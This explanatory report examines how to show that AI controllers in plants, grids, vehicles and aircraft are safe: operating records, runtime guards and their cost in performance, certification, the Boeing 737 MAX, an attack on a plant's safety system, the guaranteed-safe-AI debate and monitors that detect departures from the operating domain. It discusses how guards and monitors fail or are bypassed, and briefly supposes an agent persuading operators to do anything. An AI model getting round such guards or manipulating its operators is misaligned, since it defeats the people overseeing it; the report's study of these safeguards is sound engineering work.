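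Near misses can be used to estimate the accident rate only while the ratio of near misses to accidents stays the same, and an update could introduce a fault that causes accidents with no near misses first. Some near misses are also hard to recognise. Dietterich describes a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car may record that it kept its distance, although it would have come too close if the person had stood still. He proposes methods that calculate what would have happened otherwise. A plant could look for similar cases by checking whether an operator had corrected the controller before an alarm went off.

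Bayesian methods combine what engineers believed before a trial with its results. Suppose a design review leaves them 90 per cent sure that a controller has no dangerous fault, and any such fault would make it fail about once in 1,000 hours. After 3,000 hours without failure, they can be over 99 per cent sure. If the fault would cause a failure only once in a million hours, they remain about 90 per cent sure after the same trial, and nearly all their confidence still comes from the review. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) considers the related insurance problem of how much weight to give a driverless fleet's past record when its operating conditions change.

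Bayesian methods are useful because they require engineers to state how much they rely on earlier evidence. But for very rare failures, the conclusion depends mostly on that earlier evidence, which the fourth position was meant to replace.

### How severe a failure a record can cover

A record in service can be enough by itself when failures do limited harm, many similar units are running, and the software and conditions are fairly stable. On aviation's severity scale, this roughly covers failures up to the "major" category, which is limited to 1 in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 100 units can show that it meets that limit in about four months. The same fleet would need 34 years to show that it meets the limit for "hazardous" failures, which is longer than most controllers will stay in use. A larger fleet could shorten this, but only if the operating hours of its units were comparable.

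Road traffic is a partial exception. Car crashes rarely kill many people, and human drivers crash often enough for researchers to measure an improvement. Dietterich gives 1 in 100 million hours as the acceptable risk of death for a truck on a freeway. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 14 million hours. Even with no deaths, Waymo would need a record more than 20 times as long to show that it meets this target. Human drivers in Waymo's cities wouldn't meet it either, since they have a fatal crash about once in 2 million hours at that speed. The record is much more useful for judging whether Waymo does better than those drivers.

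The comparison hardly helps with rare catastrophes. The owner of the gas vessel was willing to tolerate one burst in 200,000 years. Even 100 identical vessels would have to run for 6,000 years without a burst to support that rate, and the old controller would probably have a clean record too.

Supporters can fairly object that conventional software has never passed such a test either. The aviation industry trusts its software standards largely because of decades of safe flying. That is also a record in service, but it is the record of a method that engineers have used on many different programs. Methods for developing learned components may build up a similar record, starting with functions whose failure does little harm, as the FAA has done with its first approvals. Until then, an operator whose controller could cause an explosion or black out a region can use a good record to choose between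 controllers, but will need other evidence to show that the plant or grid is safe.

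## What verified safety costs in performance

If a good record is not enough to show that a plant or grid is safe, its operator has to pay for other evidence. Many engineers assume that verified safety also reduces performance, because a controller that must be provably safe can't do everything an unrestricted one can. This assumption combines four separate drawbacks. A guard can reduce output when it intervenes. Engineers may choose a less capable controller because they can verify it. Certification takes money and time. And if a standard keeps AI out of a system, the operator may miss savings that AI would have produced.

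Researchers have measured the output lost to guards, though mostly in simulators and on small robots. The evidence on the rest is much thinner.

### What is lost when a guard intervenes

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports driving simulations in which a guard considerably reduces performance. The study began with an existing guard that uses laser distance measurements to find obstacles that a car's neural network has missed. This guard can only respond by stopping the car, and because it has no lane information, it may stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

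Their new guard takes the lane boundaries from the neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. To test it, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had failed to see it. They ran each arrangement ten times in each situation:

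| | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes finished, obstacle in own lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane | Average time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Earlier guard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| New guard | 0 | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the guards sacrificed no useful performance, since the alternative was a crash. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed, but the earlier guard prevented nine of the ten cars from finishing and the new one prevented three. The cars that finished under the new guard took about 44 per cent longer than the unguarded ones.

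These figures probably overstate the loss on a real road, because each run ended when the car stopped, whereas a real car could often continue. The network also missed the obstacle in every run, so the results don't show how often either guard would interrupt an ordinary drive.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a gentler response to an obstacle in the car's own lane. The guard sends the obstacle's location to the planning software and requests a new route, then brakes only if that route is also unsafe. In a different simulator, 29 of 39 cars finished using this method. The two improvements have not yet run together in one car.

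Using the network's lane boundaries has a price in safety. Bansal and colleagues prove that the new guard is as safe as the earlier one when only obstacle detection fails, but it is less safe when lane detection fails as well. Suppose wrong lane boundaries cause an accident 10 per cent of the time by themselves, an uncaught obstacle causes one 90 per cent of the time, and wrong boundaries mislead the new guard half the time. If both kinds of detection fail, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent with the earlier guard and

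0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505,

or about 51 per cent, with the new one. Without a guard it is 91 per cent.

Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane boundaries to drive safely anyway, much as it needs working brakes. This is fair, but in their test one neural network detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensors, so both detections could easily fail together. Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away.

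### Guards that slow or correct instead of stopping

The guard on Nesti and colleagues' rover usually limits the rover's speed rather than stopping it. As the rover gets closer to a wall, the limit is first 1.5 metres a second and then 1 metre a second. The guard stops the rover only in the innermost zone, and a person then has to approve a restart.

In the ordinary run reported, the guard never stopped the rover, and the speed limits had no effect because the network's speed commands never exceeded 1 metre a second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the guard slowed the rover in the bends and briefly on the straight, but the rover still finished the course without stopping. On the other test system, the balancing pendulum, the fallback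 controller took over after a hard push, steadied the pendulum and returned control to the network.

The rover stayed safe in all these demonstrations, but Nesti and colleagues don't count the guard's interventions over many runs or measure how much it slowed the rover. They also kept the side zones small, because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the network's own design limited the rover to 1 metre a second. The guard therefore avoided false stops partly by relying on a speed limit in the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed that limit.

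Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to make the safe envelope less conservative in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. A guard that always allows for every possible bend has to intervene early, even on a straight pavement. Jäger and colleagues therefore calculated a separate envelope for each range of bends, and their guard uses only those that match the path ahead.

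The guard also had two fallback controllers, one that can recover from a wider range of positions and one that gets the robot back to its path sooner. In 1,000 simulated runs with a steering fault, the pair let the main controller drift an average of 44 centimetres from the path before taking over, a modest gain over the 41 and 39 centimetres when each was used alone. The robot never left its 1-metre margin.

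The physical robot was harder to keep safe. The guard predicts where the robot will be a moment later and intervenes if the fallback could not recover from there. In the simulation, looking ahead by one control step of 0.05 seconds was enough. On the real robot, with deliberate faults on circular paths, the totals for all the fallback arrangements and bends were:

| How far ahead the guard looked | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest distance from the path |
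|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The number of faults varied between runs, so the intervention counts can't be compared as rates. The real robot needed 15 times the look-ahead that had worked in simulation to stay within its margin in every test. Looking further ahead makes the guard act earlier, which adds a safety margin but removes some of the freedom gained from the better envelope.

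Jäger and colleagues then had a neural network control the robot on an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the guard intervened three times, never for much longer than a second, and the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path. They left out interventions at the start and end of the route, which they attribute to breaks in the planned path. This is good evidence that a guard can work with little loss of performance on a robot like this one, but three runs are too few to show how it would handle rare situations.

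### Whether a controller learns less when it has to stay safe

A guard might also stop a learning program from discovering good behaviour in the first place. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) makes this complaint about power grids, where firm limits on current and voltage "heavily restrict exploration", especially early in training. The researchers therefore replaced the limits with a score for the program to minimise:

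total score = operating score + κ × violation score,

where κ sets how much a violation matters. If κ is 10, the program will accept a violation score of 1 whenever it improves the operating score by more than 10. This makes training easier, but it turns a limit into a price, which is how the first tank controller came to accept occasional overflows.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough guard makes this compromise unnecessary. Suppose a program can choose among four settings that produce 5, 7, 9 and 12 units of output, and the last would eventually cause an explosion. A perfect guard leaves the three safe settings alone and replaces the fourth with one of them. The program can still try every safe setting, so in the long run it can learn to choose the best one, which produces 9 units. The same reasoning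 applies to long sequences of decisions, because the program can treat the guard as part of its surroundings.

If the guard is too strict and also blocks the setting that produces 9, the program will use the one that produces 7. The plant then loses 2 units because the guard is imperfect. It could not have safely produced the other 3 units, between 9 and 12.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks that records rewards and safety violations separately. They report that guarded programs committed no violations during training and ended up performing as well as or better than programs trained without the guard. This is strong evidence against the claim that guarded training must produce a worse controller. But the proof assumes that engineers know the largest possible safe envelope exactly and that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time.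 It also covers only the final result of learning, not how long a program takes to reach it.

Power engineers can now measure this trade-off in a similar way with *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of five simulated power-system tasks that record performance and safety violations separately. In one task, a program decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run and how much power each should produce. Its reward depends on the operating cost, and the benchmark counts overloaded lines and shortages of reserve power as two separate types of safety violation. In another, the program runs a data centre's solar panels, battery and diesel generator, and the violations include overheated servers.

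With separate measures, researchers could train the same program with and without a guard and see how much the guard adds to the operating cost. They would still have to check the result on real equipment. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which offers similar tests for industrial planning and control, describes existing test environments for safe reinforcement learning as limited in diversity and realism.

Engineers also give up some capability when they choose a component because they can verify it. Jäger and colleagues used a simple geometric steering rule for their fallback controllers, and removed a circular calculation from it that would have made their safety bounds too loose. Bansal and colleagues used a verified obstacle detector that can detect objects but not identify them. Inside a guard, these limitations matter only when the guard intervenes. A car that had to use only verified components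 would have these limitations all the time.

Verification doesn't always reduce capability, though. The Safety Nets for aircraft collision avoidance corrected every mistake at the points in their table, but used extra memory to do so.

### What certification costs

Reliable public figures on how certification costs rise with the assurance level are hard to find, but the number of objectives in DO-178C gives a rough idea. It more than doubles from DAL D to DAL C and hardly rises after that, which suggests that the largest increase in cost is from D to C.

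The number of objectives is a poor measure of effort, because one objective can take far more work than another. DAL A has only two more objectives than DAL B, but it can require more than five times as many tests for a single line of code. For example, if a decision in landing software depends on ten conditions, two tests can satisfy the coverage rule at DAL B, while DAL A requires at least 11.

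A process plant loses some production in reaching a higher safety integrity level. The gas vessel's owner could move from SIL 2 towards SIL 3 by testing the shutdown function ten times a year instead of once. If each test stopped production for four hours, the nine extra tests would stop it for 36 hours, or about 0.4 per cent of the year's output. A plant that can test without stopping would lose much less, so the figure differs from site to site.

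There is hardly any experience from which to estimate the cost of verifying learned components. The neural network that Collins Aerospace took through the FAA's process was at DAL D, where the most difficult objectives don't apply, so a cost estimate for the same work at DAL C would be largely a guess.

The guard experiments give only a few partial figures for the effort verification takes. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one version of their fallback controller. At that rate, checking all 24 versions they considered would take about 40 hours. That is little computing time, but it leaves out the engineers' time and any independent review. Their calculation also has only two variables, the robot's distance from the path and its direction. If engineers divided each variable into 100 steps, two variables would give 10,000 combinations to check and six would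 give a trillion.

Nesti and colleagues found it much harder to divide the sensors, connections and processor cores between the trusted and untrusted parts on the rover than on the pendulum. They warn that the extra complexity can slow development.

The cost of verification depends heavily on which component needs the safety evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a learned controller saves a plant $300,000 a year. A verified guard costing $1 million would pay for itself in a little over three years. Certifying the learned controller itself for $20 million would take 67 years to pay off, and retraining the controller could mean repeating some of the work. The example illustrates why a plant with a suitable guard has little reason to certify its controller.

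### Energy savings that safety standards may block

Excluding AI from safety functions might also mean losing environmental benefits. In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) argue that IEC 61508 has held back AI that could save energy and reduce emissions. They treat the standard's "not recommended" rating for AI as a practical ban at SIL 2 and above.

Their most concrete example is the heating that keeps railway switches free of snow and ice. Sweden spends €10 million to €15 million a year on heating 6,800 switches and crossings. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, uses up to 230 gigawatt-hours a year to heat 64,000 switches. AI could predict snow and ice, so the heaters would run only when needed.

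Those figures are what the heating uses, and Sovrano and Masetti don't measure how much of it AI would save. If better predictions cut that use by a fifth, Germany would save up to 46 gigawatt-hours a year and Sweden €2 million to €3 million. But ordinary sensors that detect moisture as well as temperature, for example, might achieve some of that saving without AI.

A guard might preserve part of the saving too. The simplest one would turn the heaters on whenever the rail was below freezing, but it would also heat the switches on cold, dry days, when a good snow forecast would be most useful. To keep the heaters off on those days, the railway would have to trust either the forecast or a verified moisture sensor. A wrong forecast also matters less if the signalling keeps trains away from a switch that hasn't locked into position, as it normally does, because a frozen switch would then mostly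 cause delays.

Several of their other examples don't need AI in a safety function. They include a program that predicts which alarms will repeatedly switch on and off, and another that diagnoses faults in chemical equipment. A plant could use either to advise its maintenance staff while keeping its conventional shutdown system. The controller at ENEOS Materials already saves steam with the plant's existing interlocks in place.

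Sovrano and Masetti expected the EU's AI Act to lead to a revised or replacement standard by 2024, which would probably be more open to AI. In 2026, the ISO and IEC were still drafting their requirements for AI in functional safety. The standards may therefore still discourage some useful applications, but no one has proven that they block large energy savings.

### How a trusted guard can increase output

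Safety and performance compete less when protection lets a plant run closer to a limit. Suppose a chemical reactor produces more as it gets hotter, but the reaction runs out of control above 200 °C. The temperature can rise by 3 degrees a minute, and operators need five minutes to respond, so they keep it at 185 °C or below. A verified automatic trip that acts within half a minute would need a margin of only 1.5 degrees. With a further margin for error, the reactor might run at 195 °C. If each extra degree raises output by 0.3 per cent, running 10 degrees hotter would raise it by 3 per cent.

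The gain depends on how often the trip stops the reactor. The plant makes three per cent of its yearly output in about 263 hours. If every shutdown loses 24 hours of production, 11 extra shutdowns a year would cancel the gain. A guard that is safe but shuts the reactor down on a false alarm every month would therefore leave the plant worse off. The plant would also need the trip more often if it ran closer to the limit, so by the layer-of-protection calculation the trip would have to be more reliable.

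The costs of verified safety should be weighed against the accidents it prevents. With only its relief valve for protection, the gas vessel with the AI controller would burst 0.01 times a year. If a burst costs $50 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, which would outweigh energy savings of $300,000 a year from the controller. With a shutdown function that meets the company's target of 0.000005 bursts a year, the expected loss falls to $250 a year. The shutdown function therefore makes the AI worth installing, even without counting the deaths it could prevent.

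### Where the price is small, large or unknown

A guard seems to reduce performance only slightly when it can measure the hazard directly and correct the controller without stopping the system. The rover and the delivery robot both meet these conditions. A slow process in a chemical plant probably does too, provided its sensors are reliable and false shutdowns are rare.

The performance loss can be large when the guard can't distinguish harmless situations from dangerous ones, as the earlier driving guard could not. It is also large when the fallback does much less than the main controller, or when stopping itself causes harm. For example, a power grid can't disconnect a region every time its controller makes a doubtful decision.

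For working grids, chemical plants and aircraft, the performance lost to verified safety is still mostly unmeasured. An operator could get a first estimate by running a learned controller and its guard while only the existing controller operates the equipment. Engineers would count how often the guard would have blocked a command and estimate the output lost each time. The count would probably be too low, because the existing controller would keep the equipment out of some states that the learned one would have reached. The engineers would therefore need to keep counting after the learned controller took over.

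## What happens when the specification or its assumptions are wrong

An operator who gives up money and output for verified safety wastes them if the specification leaves out the real hazard. If the solvent in the first tank foamed and spilled at 9.4 metres, a guard set to 9.5 metres would not prevent the spill, even though the proof that the level stays below 9.5 metres would still be correct. In aviation, a mistake of this kind contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

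### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the nose too easy to raise in some steep manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

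MCAS was a conventional program with no AI, but it worked much like a guard. It checked a measurement and overrode the pilot when the aircraft seemed to be approaching a dangerous condition.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a mechanic replaced that sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Denpasar, Indonesia, on 28 October 2018. The replacement gave false readings, and on the flight to Jakarta MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

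The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while they struggled to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

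### How a single sensor passed certification

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two classes below "catastrophic". Aviation rules allow a major failure up to once per 100,000 flight hours and, unlike a catastrophic one, allow it to result from a single fault. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have about ten such activations a year within that limit.

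That classification made sense only if pilots could quickly stop the movement every time. Boeing assumed that they would begin to correct it within about four seconds. After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB was concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. The false sensor reading had also set off other warnings, so the crews faced several alarms at once. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the sensor fault that would have produced those alarms.

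Boeing had evidence against its assumption. The House committee describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and considered the result catastrophic.

During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum distance it could move the stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the "major" classification. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send certification documents detailing the change to the FAA, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about it.

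After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee concluded that a regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months. The committee also found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so the 737 MAX is only a partial example of a system that met its specification and still killed people.

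### Failures of specification and failures of oversight

The hazard classification and the assumed response time were errors in the specification. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". A more independent regulator might not have caught these errors, because an FAA engineer who repeated Boeing's analysis with the same assumption about pilots would probably have reached the same classification.

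Oversight failed when information that contradicted the assumption did not reach people who could act on it. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, who represent the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. Some at Boeing knew about the ten-second test but did not report it to the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation among the committee's five main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment.

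The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but the Indonesian investigation also found several causes. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigation listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing had set off the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. A complete entry in the maintenance log might have saved the second Lion Air crew despite the faulty specification.

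Unreported changes to a guard and wrong assumptions about how quickly people respond need different remedies. A regulator can require a company to report every change, and can check that it does. Finding out that pilots need ten seconds instead of four requires a realistic test, with all the alarms sounding. Any plant that relies on an operator to take over from a learned controller needs the same kind of test.

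### An attack on a plant's safety system

In 2017, attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed their own software on the controllers of its safety instrumented system, the separate system that shuts down the process in an emergency. The attack was discovered after the controllers shut down part of the plant, apparently because of a mistake in the attackers' software. Nobody was hurt.

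Engineers normally check the independence of control and safety systems by looking for accidental faults that could affect both, such as a shared sensor. An attacker can disable the two systems deliberately, and can choose when to do it. On the gas vessel with the AI controller, the relief valve fails 1 time in 100 and the upgraded shutdown function 5 times in 10,000, so a rise in pressure normally leads to a burst

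0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.000005,

or 5 times in a million. If an attacker has disabled the shutdown function and then drives up the pressure, the vessel bursts 1 time in 100, which is 2,000 times as often.

The relief valve still works because it is a mechanical device with no network connection. This is a good reason to keep at least one protection that contains no software in any plant that connects a learned controller to outside computers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a slogan from British security guidance, "if it's not secure it's not safe". The slogan applies to proofs too, since a proof about one program does not cover another that an attacker has put in its place.

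### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI relies on proofs about a mathematical model of the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that this only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer engineers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but he thinks its supporters overstate what it can do for AI. He also says that even a small language model is far too large for today's verification tools.

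Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in an essay, and Nora Ammann, now the director of ARIA's programme, replied to it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance spacecraft's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't ruin it. He also argues that a useful proof would need very detailed data about the initial state of the world. And even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the user's machine is built exactly as the proof describes.

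Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, accepts that any guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can leave out most details as long as everything in it is true. For the solvent tank, "the pump delivers at most 6 cubic metres a minute" is enough for a proof, even if nobody knows the exact flow. The proof also doesn't need a complete description of the starting conditions, and it can fall short of certainty, as the original proposal already allowed.

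She also limits the proposal in ways that address some of the criticism. The proofs would not cover the weights of a large AI model. The finished system would keep the original proposal's monitor and backup controller. The method suits fields where the science is well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe.

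One critic, who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, complained in the comments that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to show that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to show that it is important. The complaint is fair, because a proof about a grid controller could be very useful to the grid's owner and still do little about the AI systems that most worry the proposal's supporters. The critic also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old, but a proven grid controller still seems far off.

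The same critic was less convincing in arguing that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A guarantee about the tank depends on the pump's capacity, and a monitor can detect that somebody has fitted a bigger pump.

An argument about DNA shows what happens when supporters narrow a specification. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the original proposal, answered beneath Ammann's reply that a DNA-making machine would only have to refuse any sequence not on an approved list. That is much easier to prove, but a biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences are safe enough to approve. This moves the problem, as Hatfield-Dodds says, but perhaps for the better, because other experts can examine the list.

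### A tank, a grid and an open-ended agent

For a tank, moving the problem into the world model clearly helps. The model depends on a few facts, such as the pump's capacity and the number of inlets, and an engineer can check most of them by walking around the tank. The engineer might still overlook foam, but that is a much smaller risk than trusting a neural network in every possible situation.

A power grid is a harder case. The equations for power flow are well established, as Ammann's argument requires, but engineers also have to choose which combinations of failures the proof should cover, and that choice would matter as much as the proof itself. In a grid with 200 large power stations and lines, there are 200 ways to lose one, 19,900 ways to lose two and about 1.3 million ways to lose three. No controller can keep the grid safe if too many of them fail, so the specification has to set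 a limit. If the limit is two, a storm that disables three can cause a blackout without contradicting the proof. Such a proof would still be valuable, because operators could concentrate on the larger failures it leaves out.

For an open-ended agent, the critics are mostly right. An agent that writes to control-room staff, changes settings and orders repairs can cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a cautious but true model of human psychology. If the model included the possibility that a message might persuade an operator to do anything, no message would count as safe. If it excluded that possibility, the proof would depend on a doubtful claim about people. As with a guard, engineers can only confine the agent to actions they know how to check, and this leaves the agent as unpredictable as before.

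Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that guaranteed safe AI explicitly covers three: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system against them. It leaves out searching for hazards, validating the requirements and making the overall safety case, which they consider the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps.

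### How a safety case can mislead

A safety case can be well organised and still be wrong. The people who write it usually want the system to go into service, so they tend to look for evidence that supports their argument. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance.

Their main remedy is to record doubts, which they call defeaters, in the safety case itself. A defeater can challenge any claim or piece of evidence. For the claim that the solvent can't pass 9.5 metres, a defeater might be "solvent could enter through a pipe that is missing from the drawings". An engineer then has to refute it, for instance by inspecting the tank, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The defeater and its answer stay in the document so that a later reviewer can check whether the answer still holds after the plant changes. Somebody can also write a counter-case,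 a full argument that the system is unsafe. For MCAS, an obvious defeater to the four-second assumption was that a failed sensor would also set off other alarms.

A safety case can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the more useful claim that people want to draw from it, and ask how much the test should change anyone's mind. Suppose engineers are 80 per cent sure that pilots will respond to a fault in time. In a simulator session with a single alarm, the pilots would succeed 95 per cent of the time if the engineers were right and 90 per cent of the time if they were wrong. After a successful session, the engineers should be

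(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.81,

or 81 per cent sure, so they have learned almost nothing. If the session included every alarm, and pilots would succeed only 10 per cent of the time if the engineers were wrong, a success should make them about 97 per cent sure. In a safety case, both sessions might appear as "pilots passed the simulator test".

Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. A safety case for a learned controller might cover the network and its guard but leave out how the supplier distributes updates, and a bad update could reach every plant on the same day.

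They want the finished argument to be so strong that nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict. That is a useful aim, but it depends on the imagination of the people looking for objections. If nobody at the plant has ever seen the solvent foam, the search for defeaters may miss it.

### Detecting when a system has left its operational domain

When a safety case has missed something, the operator may still be able to notice that conditions have changed. This requires a description of the operational domain that a computer can check while the system runs. Experts usually write the description by hand, but they can struggle to say which combinations of conditions belong in it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded operation instead:

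1. Engineers collect records of conditions that belong in the domain, remove near-duplicates and set some records aside.
2. Each remaining record gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance from the record. A record with close neighbours has a wider influence than an isolated one.
3. The program combines the scores. If two records give a new condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8.
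4. If a condition that is known to lie outside the domain scores too high, the program narrows the influence of the records responsible.
5. Engineers use the records they set aside to choose a minimum score, so that no more than a stated share of ordinary conditions counts as outside.

A simpler method draws the smallest convex shape around all the data, but that shape can include gaps where the system has never operated. Christensen and colleagues tested both methods on the VCAS collision-avoidance system after removing one region from its data. The simpler method wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points from that region, while the new method accepted 4 per cent. That figure fell to 0.6 per cent when they also supplied examples from the region, labelled as points to reject.

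They also tried the method on the full data for VCAS and its turning counterpart, HCAS. Over 99 per cent of the test conditions it accepted were inside the known domain. However, it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid test conditions for VCAS and 46 per cent for HCAS when the minimum score was set so that up to 10 per cent of ordinary conditions would count as outside. The recorded data did not cover large parts of the domain, and the method treats conditions missing from the data as unsafe.

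That error is cautious, but it could make a monitor hard to use. If a monitor checked a plant once a second and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary conditions, it would raise an average of six false alarms a minute. Even at 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 86 a day, although many would come in clusters. Engineers could reduce false alarms by lowering the minimum score, but the monitor might then miss some real departures.

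Christensen and colleagues also caution that their method shows where a system has operated, not where it is safe. If a plant has often run in a dangerous condition without an accident, the derived domain will include that condition. They have not tested how well the method works when conditions in service differ from those in the data, or when some records are mislabelled. They regard the result as one piece of evidence for a safety case.

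A monitor can also only detect a change that shows up in its measurements. On the 737 MAX, a comparison of the two sensors would have revealed the fault. Boeing had intended the aircraft to have an alert for exactly this disagreement, but the House committee found that it did not work on the MAX. (It worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display.)

Even a correct warning can come too late. Suppose the owner of the solvent tank that overflows at 10 metres fits a larger pump, so the level can rise by 0.4 metres a minute instead of the 0.2 the engineers assumed. A monitor needs a minute of measurements to detect the faster rise, and the guard needs another 2.5 minutes to close the valve. In those 3.5 minutes, the solvent can rise by 1.4 metres. With a sensor error of up to 0.1 metres, the monitor can prevent an overflow only if the fast rise begins while the sensor shows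 8.5 metres or less. If the rise begins higher up, the guard, which still acts at 9.4 metres, would also close the valve too late.

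## What institutions would have to change

The guard on the solvent tank closes its valve too late because the owner fitted a larger pump and nobody repeated the calculation. A faster monitor would help, but so would a rule that an engineer must redo the calculation before the pump is changed, and an inspector to check. Dietterich uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's description of safety, in which people do most of the controlling. The organisations that build, run and maintain a system are part of its safety controls, as are regulators and elected officials. These people have to correct for disturbances such as budget cuts and staff losses.

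### What binds operators and developers in December 2026

The European Union has detailed rules for AI in infrastructure, but the main ones don't apply yet. Its AI Act puts some systems in a high-risk class, whose suppliers must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the National Law Review reported, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. For AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, says these dates are fixed and advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

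An AI system falls into the infrastructure class only if it meets three conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft European Commission guidelines. The system must be a safety component. It must help to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And its operator must be an organisation that the authorities have designated as critical under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at a smaller one that hasn't been designated. Chemical plants like the one at Yokkaichi aren't among the sectors covered, although the product rules might apply to some of their equipment.

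Under the draft, a safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, draws the line like this:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| An AI pressure sensor in a water system | A tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| A program that adjusts traffic lights | A program that analyses traffic but changes nothing itself |
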